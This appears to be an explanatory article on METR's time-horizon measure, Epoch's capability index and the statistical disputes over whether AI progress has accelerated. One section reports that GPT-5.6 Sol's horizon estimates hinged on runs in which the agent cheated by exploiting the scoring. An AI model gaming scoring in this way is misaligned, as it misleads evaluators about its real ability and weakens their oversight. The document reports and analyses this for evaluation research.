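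Research on test-takers supports part of this. Their completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution, and in a common statistical model, differences in ability multiply or divide the time needed. Kwa and colleagues found that in METR's data, too, different people's times on the same task were roughly lognormal. When they gave contractors four small jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

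A task therefore has no single human time, and every horizon depends on whose times are used. If contractors always took ten times as long as maintainers, the choice would have little effect on the growth of horizons, because dividing every task length by ten leaves the doublings unchanged. But the ratio can vary with task length, and then the choice also changes the size of the gains.

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark annotators' time estimates. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose from 50 seconds to 51 minutes, a factor of about 60, or almost six doublings. On METR's own suite, the same two models had horizons of 6.4 and 39 minutes, a factor of six, or less than three doublings. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the annotators' estimates, which were far below the times contractors needed for the easiest tasks.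 The two suites also contain different work, which could explain part of the difference.

Nguyen and Fithian tested how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it and fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, as Lewis's account would suggest, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

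On short tasks, people spent much of their time getting started, which may help explain the flat stretch. In recordings that METR staff reviewed, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on tasks of five to 15 minutes. The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's horizons nearly match those from the straight-line method.

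They also estimated each model's ability directly in log-odds. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. On METR's suite, a doubling of the horizon is therefore nearly equivalent to a fixed increase in the log-odds of success. This doesn't prove that ability has grown in equal steps, because log-odds are only one possible scale.

### Human time as a measure of labour

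The most direct reply to Lewis is that human time matters for its own sake. Employers pay for labour largely by the hour, so Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of task an agent can complete may indicate its economic value better than its accuracy on short questions. An agent that can do a ten-hour job instead of a five-hour one replaces twice as much paid work each time it succeeds, whether or not its underlying ability has doubled.

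Lewis considers this reply himself and accepts that treating longer tasks as greater productivity is "not a crazy bid", but he objects that task length is only loosely linked to useful work. An agent that can do eight-hour tasks from METR's suite can't necessarily do a day's work at a particular company, where employees rely on knowledge of the project and deal with other people.

Lewis also asks whether time could be the right measure of ability, and our intuitions compress large differences as our eyes do with brightness. He concedes that the numbers fit either view, but thinks that measuring ability in minutes leads to odd conclusions. For example, the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

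That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because anything that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling than in all the earlier ones together. Savings that earn compound interest grow this way too, and the gains are real. The comparison seems odd only when minutes are treated as a measure of ability. For tasks like METR's and people like those METR timed, a doubling of the time horizon means that an agent can replace twice as much human work in a single run. Concluding that the agent's ability has also doubled requires a further argument about how ability relates to time, which neither the fitted curve nor the compounding formula supplies.

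## Why time horizons become uncertain when the hardest tasks are solved

A time horizon can in principle grow without limit, but METR can only test agents on the tasks it has, and the longest of the 228 tasks in the suite described so far takes a person just under 30 hours. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks shorter than the horizon, which the agent mostly passes, and longer tasks, which it mostly fails. When the best agents began to pass the longest tasks too, METR lost much of its evidence about how long a task has to be before they mostly fail.

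### Why the estimate needs failures

METR chooses the horizon and slope that make an agent's actual results most probable. With the slope fixed, a longer horizon makes every pass more probable and every failure less probable, so only failures limit the estimate. If an agent passed every run, a longer horizon would always fit better, and there would be no best value.

Suppose an evaluator had only one run at each of five 20-hour tasks, and assumed a slope of 0.6 log-odds units per doubling of task length, typical of earlier models.

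| Tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 13 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 32 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 99 hours |
| 5 of 5 | no limit |

A fourth pass triples the estimate, and a fifth leaves it without any limit. METR's real fit is steadier because it also uses the results on shorter tasks. But those results help estimate a 30-hour horizon only if the success rate keeps falling along the same curve at lengths where METR has few or no tasks.

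### Confidence intervals

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the real ones, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Some draws leave out most of the long tasks that the agent failed, and these produce very long horizons. The upper end of the interval therefore tends to be much further from the estimate than the lower end.

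| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 228 tasks | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 228 tasks | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 170 tasks | 289 min | 110 to 1,268 min | 4.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 228 tasks | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

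The first four rows come from METR's January announcement. On the older suite, the upper bound of Opus 4.5's interval was 21 hours. The Decoder reported that METR said this was probably noise from limited data. The newer suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper bound fell to 12 hours. Most of that improvement disappeared with Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper bound of its interval is more than twice the length of the longest task it attempted.

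Lee quotes a warning from METR's David Rein that the measurement is "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 was above the previous trend line, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. METR now states on the chart that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Mythos Preview's interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's, but its estimate is hardly more precise, because it is a lower bound near the limit of what the suite can measure.

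It may still be possible to rank Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, even though the interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon lies entirely inside Opus 4.6's. Both models attempted the same suite, and much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in it. An unusually easy set of long tasks would lengthen both horizons together, so the order of two models can be much clearer than the length of either horizon.

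### Runs in which the agent cheated

When an agent's time horizon is near the limit of what a task suite can measure, a few scoring decisions can affect the estimate more than the agent's performance does. In June 2026 METR published three time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depends on how METR counts the runs in which the agent cheated by exploiting the scoring, and METR did not regard the results as robust.

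Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a pass gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Leaving such runs out can make the agent look better than it is, because it may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest.

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, but the corresponding success rates differ less. With the slope of 0.41 calculated earlier for Opus 4.5, a model with the lowest horizon would pass 50% of 11-hour tasks, and one with the highest would pass 87%. Only the lowest value lies within the range METR considers reliable. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

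### How the slope changes the horizon

If an agent passes 75% of four-hour tasks and there are no tasks longer than that to test it on, its time horizon depends on how steeply its success rate falls beyond four hours.

| Slope (log-odds lost per doubling) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.41 | 26 hours |
| 0.6 | 14 hours |
| 0.8 | 10 hours |

Anything that flattens the fitted curve therefore lengthens a strong agent's horizon. The curve-fitting mistake that METR fixed in March had this effect, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR explains in its note on modelling choices that its software had penalised steep slopes, a standard technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

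Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR's fit penalises each result by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. If the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, the penalty for a failure is 0.69. If it predicted 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9, ten times as much. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fit minimises the total penalty by making the whole curve shallower.

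This is why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine when METR counts its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes. Its 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 loses much of its 50% horizon this way, because its horizon is the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

One remedy is to give all models' curves the same slope. METR compared shared and separate slopes by cross-validation, leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. A shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on both of METR's measures of error, and better than the alternatives, which included curves with a built-in failure rate on easy tasks and curves with no fixed formula. METR's figures imply that a shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.3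 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours.

### A few tasks, imprecisely timed

METR has published about 15% of its tasks and keeps the rest private. Most models' 50% time horizons change by 5% to 10% when METR leaves out the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's falls from 12 hours to just over seven.

Nearly all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR thinks the gain is probably genuine. Even so, almost five hours of the 12-hour estimate depend largely on a few tasks of one kind.

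The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When METR uses someone's estimate of the length instead of a timed attempt, the factor is about four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some whose lengths were overestimated, so their true lengths are probably shorter on average. These overestimates exaggerate the horizons of the agents that pass the tasks.

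To estimate the size of this effect, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, observed how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this method suggests a time horizon 25% to 40% lower, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12.0 hours |
| Every run at a task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours |
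| One slope for all models | 8.3 hours |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

All of these values lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours but below the published estimate of 12 hours. That estimate is therefore towards the high end of what reasonable analyses produce, although METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of model.

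### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's shared-slope curve as their baseline and replaced its straight line with the flexible curve mentioned in the previous section. Their data included models up to Mythos Preview and 79 families of tasks. The new formula is

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the shared slope, and f is a function, the same for all models, that can take any shape that never makes longer tasks easier. METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but this did not improve its predictions, probably because a single model's results contain too little information to determine the curve's shape.

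A second version gives each task its own difficulty, using human time as a guide. It allows for tasks in the same family being harder or easier than their length suggests. It also accounts for repeated runs by one model on the same task being very similar, so a sixth run adds much less information than the first.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups, fitted each curve to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the agent passes and 0.64 if it fails. Other measures tested the 50% and 80% horizons themselves. Combining the measures with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons.

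Both new versions predicted better than the shared-slope baseline in all 12, and the baseline had beaten METR's original separate slopes in 11. Most of the new versions' advantage comes from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

The improvement comes from tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, a range over which difficulty barely rises. A tiny gain in ability can therefore move a model's 50% point from one end of the range to the other. As a result, some of the mid-strength models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Moving from a four-minute horizon to a 15-minute one also changes success rates less, at every task length, than other steps of similar size on METR's chart.

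The flat stretch lies far below the horizons of current models, but longer tasks could have the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If it hardly rose between 30 and 200 hours, a modest improvement in agents would look enormous. If it rose steeply there, the horizon would seem to stall even as agents kept improving.

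### Objections to the tasks and the people

Some critics think that better curves can't fix the measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because METR used contrived tasks and timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people on them.

METR concedes much of the first point, and Witkin takes several of his examples from METR's paper. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to conserve a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate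 all jobs.

On the second point, METR reports that most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They typically made about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human time and used a value supplied by an expert. So Witkin is right that the sample is small and unrepresentative. The direction of the bias is less clear. These testers may work faster than most programmers, which would shorten the recorded times, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, which would lengthen them.

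Time horizons are informative about self-contained software tasks that a program can score. Nguyen and Fithian could predict how models would perform on families of tasks excluded from the fit, and the time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty well over most of the range. Witkin's conclusion therefore goes too far if it means that horizons contain no useful information. His objection is much stronger against using them to forecast the replacement of whole occupations.

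### Why the trend is steadier than the values

If METR's testers were all three times too slow, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The same is true of any bias that multiplies every horizon by the same amount. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calculated that even a tenfold error in all the horizons would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about two years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, and the doubling time was then seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error would shift the date by one year.

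When METR changed its task suite in January, some models' time horizons shifted by more than half, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. It stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

The protection fails when the error differs between short and long tasks. When METR checked its result on SWE-bench Verified, it found a doubling time of under three months, compared with seven months on its own suite, in large part because the time estimates for the easiest repairs were too low.

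A doubling time calculated over a short period is sensitive to each model's horizon. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the published horizons imply a doubling time of 56 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon were the 7.2 hours that the private tasks suggest, and Opus 4.5's stayed about the same, the doubling time would be about 130 days. A trend through many models over several years depends much less on any one model's horizon.

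### Doubling times

METR's published doubling times depend on the period they cover and on the tasks.

| Models and task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, 170 tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, 170 tasks | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, 228 tasks | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, 170 tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, 228 tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
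| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

Changing the suite in January made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster, even though the models were the same. On the new suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two suites' intervals for growth since 2023 overlap, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each interval accounts for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the suites share most of their tasks.

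METR calculated the January figures before it removed the penalty on steep slopes. The penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so the corrected doubling time since 2024 should be somewhat longer than 89 days. The November figure of 3.6 months is also longer, and it is close to the figure from the 170-task suite.

Every row shows rapid growth, and the rows that start in 2024 all give a doubling time of roughly three to four months. The exact pace is less certain than the decimals suggest. Exchanging some of the tasks changes the estimate by about as much as the difference between growth of 10 times a year and 17 times a year, and those two rates lead to very different forecasts. The next section considers whether growth really sped up in 2024.

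### Trajectories that the data can't separate

The shape of the trend is harder to establish than its recent pace. Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 post, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories. This matters because trajectories with the same first doubling time can diverge later. A horizon that doubles every four months will fall behind one whose first doubling takes four months and whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before.

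| Time elapsed | Growth with a constant doubling time | Growth with shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 10 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | nearly 4 million times |

After one year, the two scenarios differ by a factor of 1.3, which is far less than the uncertainty in a single time horizon, but after three years they are very different.

METR reports that an exponential trend fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR acknowledges that small differences in the data would then produce very different ceilings. The observed growth is good evidence that horizons have risen roughly exponentially, but much weaker evidence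 that they will continue to do so.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR's own checks support a smaller correction in the same direction. Reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and correcting for noise in the task lengths might add another 20%. Together, these changes would multiply an 80% horizon by up to about 2.4.

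### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by building longer ones. On 20 November it published a new version of its chart, based on a suite called TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

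The suite now includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the previous one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The fit had lacked tasks that strong agents fail. Longer tasks provide them, but are also the hardest to time. METR relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in the previous suite, and such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of four, which makes any horizon based on them similarly uncertain.

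Some abilities kept improving exponentially on the new tasks, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The continued growth matters more than the exact figure because it makes it less likely that the earlier growth was specific to one set of tasks.

METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance.

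Models' judgement appears to have improved despite these weaker results. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But this change in grade can't be converted into a doubling time, and there is no evidence that it represents as much progress as a year's growth in time horizons on coding tasks.

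The gap is likely due in part to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Automatic scoring also lets researchers run thousands of attempts and fit a time horizon, so training tends to work best on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

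## Capability indices and whether progress has a true scale

A capability index combines many benchmarks so that harder ones can still measure progress after easier ones saturate. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it.

They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's predicted score is then

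score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ converts log-odds into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty.

The method is closely related to item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together from results on individual questions. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question, because developers often publish only average scores. This let them combine 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. But splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index without adding any information.

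### Joining two benchmarks

Suppose three models have taken an easy benchmark, a hard one, or both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If we give the easy benchmark the same values here, A's score of 27% corresponds to a capability of −1, and B's 88% to a capability of 2.

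B's score on the hard benchmark corresponds to log-odds of −2. If that benchmark also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 4, and C, which scores 50% on it, must also have a capability of 4. This places A and C five units apart on the same scale, although they have no benchmark in common.

But the hard benchmark's slope might be 2. B's score would then imply a difficulty of 3, C's capability would also be 3, and the gap between B and C would shrink from two units to one. The three models' scores aren't enough to determine which slope is right. Testing A on the hard benchmark would barely help, because A would score 0.7% with one slope and 0.03% with the other. Estimating the slope requires several models with mid-range scores on both benchmarks.

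Ho and colleagues therefore leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same models

From 2023 onwards, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, close to a straight line. METR's time horizons rose exponentially over the same years. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures for models that had both, and found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit):

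time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The table starts from GPT-4's capability of 1.60 and adds a year's progress at a time.

| Capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3.25 | 28 hours |

Each row adds 0.55 units but multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. On a graph, the left-hand column would be a straight line and the right-hand column a steep curve, though both describe the same models.

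The two measures also roughly agree for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under the formula. Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one original unit equal to 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on which version of Sonnet Epoch means. The four-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 should then multiply the horizon by 1.7 to 1.9. METR measured a factor of 2.5, a small discrepancy given how uncertain Opus 4.6's horizon is.

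The ECI doesn't need timed tasks, so Epoch AI can use almost any benchmark. But the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian note.

### Lewis's argument against the index

Lewis thinks that neither graph shows how fast AI is really progressing. His case against the index has four premises:

1. To say that progress has sped up is to compare the sizes of gains, which requires an interval scale.
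2. Benchmark scores show which model is better, but not by how much.
3. The index gets its intervals from the logistic curve that its designers assumed.
4. Designers build benchmarks to separate current models, so the tests change along with the models.

He concludes that when the index appears to accelerate, the cause may be the tests and not the models.

The need for an interval scale is hard to dispute, but a claim of acceleration can hold despite some uncertainty about the intervals. If progress speeds up under every plausible way of stretching the scale, the claim holds whichever one is correct. Lewis himself accepts that people can sometimes rank differences as well as things. For example, most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, though democracy has no unit.

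The ECI was meant to provide more than the ordering that raw scores give. It would do so if all benchmarks also had the same slope, because an extra unit of capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Chess ratings have this property, since a 100-point lead gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level. But the ECI's benchmarks have different slopes, so a unit that multiplies the odds by 2.7 on one benchmark may multiply them by 7.4 on another.

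Even with equal slopes, the index would measure only the odds of passing benchmark questions. Lewis gives the example of chess engines, which never lose to people. Measured by the odds of winning, they are immeasurably better than people, but much of their advantage is that they don't make clear mistakes, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

### How much depends on the logistic curve

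Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted the scores about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line. But they imply different distances between models. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is about as large a gain as going from 95% to 98% on the logistic curve, but almost eight times as large on the straight line.

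Enough data can show which curve fits better. Chess officials switched from a curve based on the normal distribution to the logistic curve because weaker players were winning more often than the old curve predicted. The same test doesn't work for AI benchmarks, because the two curves differ most for very likely and very unlikely results, and benchmark scores near 0% or 100% are too noisy.

Lewis concedes that a different curve would leave the broad trend much the same. This makes sense because most models have middle-range scores on some benchmarks, and the curves nearly agree in that range. The trend also persists when the selection of benchmarks changes. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases.

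But the persistence of the broad trend is only weak evidence that the intervals are right. Lewis calculates a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their plain ranks, so a graph of ranks looks similar. Ranks don't measure speed, because a developer who released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one would raise the best model's rank by 100 places instead of one. The stable trend therefore makes it very likely that the best models kept improving, but it doesn't show whether they improved twice as fast in one year as in another.

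According to Lewis, Epoch AI maintains that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models seem. Ho and colleagues found regularities that offer some support for this. Capability rises almost linearly over time, even though the fit uses no dates, and it rises linearly with the logarithms of training compute and time horizon. A badly distorted scale would be unlikely to show such simple relationships with three separate quantities.

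However, two of those straight lines appear only after taking logarithms. Raising e to the power of 3.69 times the capability gives a different index that rises linearly with the time horizon and exponentially over time. The regularities can't show which index is linear in ability.

People's impressions of the models don't settle whether progress has a true scale. In an earlier fit of the index that included older models, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the older jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that steady releases before GPT-5 made it less surprising, and that data on the older models are sparse. Either explanation could be right, but both weaken the claim that the index tracks how impressive models seem.

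### Tests that change with the models

Benchmark designers target current models, but this distorts the index only if the slope, which accounts for how sharply a test separates models, is estimated incorrectly. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 2 but an estimated slope of 1.5. A model whose score rises from 27% to 73% has gained one unit of capability, but the index shows a gain of 1.33.

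School testing has the same difficulty. Researchers who follow children over many years have to link easy tests for young pupils to harder ones for older pupils. Lewis reports that the differences between children can widen or narrow with age depending on the linking method, with little evidence to decide between methods. Human tests also have far better data, often with hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers. The ECI now has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

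Ho and colleagues checked a related worry, that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on ones they don't, a statistically insignificant difference equivalent to less than three months of progress. But both groups contained only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so the comparison can't show whether newer tests in general favour newer models.

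A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models scored worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests how well models recognize places from images. If designers add many difficult coding benchmarks to the index, models that are unusually good at code will rise in it even if they haven't improved at anything else.

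### The acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' capabilities, the bend fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the bend and by 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated a speedup of about 90%. Such bends can be spurious, since the method also reported a bend in an average of 38% of cases in simulated data with no acceleration.

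Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It fits eight kinds of trend to the early data, compares how well each predicts the scores of models from the next six months, and repeats this with progressively more data. The test covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The logarithm matters because a horizon in minutes accelerates even when its doubling time is constant.

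For the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

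Lewis offers another explanation for the 2024 bend. Many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models. On average, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values. If the newer benchmarks are unusually good at separating reasoning models from each other, the index may have shifted towards what those models do best, and steady progress would then appear to speed up.

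He sees the same problem in METR's suite, because progress in raw scores sped up at roughly the point where the suite moves from single-step tasks to longer ones. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because small differences at each step compound. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%.

Much of that effect disappears when success rates are converted to log-odds, as they are in METR's curve. The single step gains 0.75 and the ten-step task gains 1.02, or 1.4 times as much. For tasks that an agent passes about half the time, the compounding formula never gives a ratio above 1.4, regardless of the number of steps. Ho and colleagues put METR's 2024 acceleration at about 1.75 times, based on a doubling time that fell from seven months to four. Compounding could therefore explain only part of the acceleration.

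WeirdML fits both accounts. It should show no artificial bend on Lewis's account, because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. Epoch AI considers it a setting that developers haven't trained for, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any bend hard to detect.

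Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. An accurate index would also show steeper slopes for newer benchmarks if they really did separate models more sharply. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes in the fit only because most recent models score near the maximum on them. Lewis did not refit the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks. Doing so would test his explanation more directly, although the data might be too sparse to give a clear answer.

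Nearly everything both sides report is compatible with a real acceleration in mathematics and programming, though its size is uncertain and there is no proof that it extends to other fields. Epoch AI itself warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on those two fields, which developers have deliberately targeted for improvement. Lewis's argument does undermine the idea that the ECI and METR's horizons confirm each other independently, because both may have gained harder reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrived.

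### METR's study inside Anthropic

A newer claim of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released.

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newsletter thezvi notes that an earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models were added, was about 1.7. It also says that one could still argue from released models alone that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos.

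Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

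Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison.

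Lewis's objection applies fully to the 1.9 figure, which is a ratio between two rates on the index. If each point gained since October 2025 represents only three-quarters as much improvement as an earlier point, the acceleration is 1.4. If it represents half as much, there has been no acceleration. Nobody has shown that the scale is distorted by that much, but a good fit to benchmark scores doesn't rule it out.

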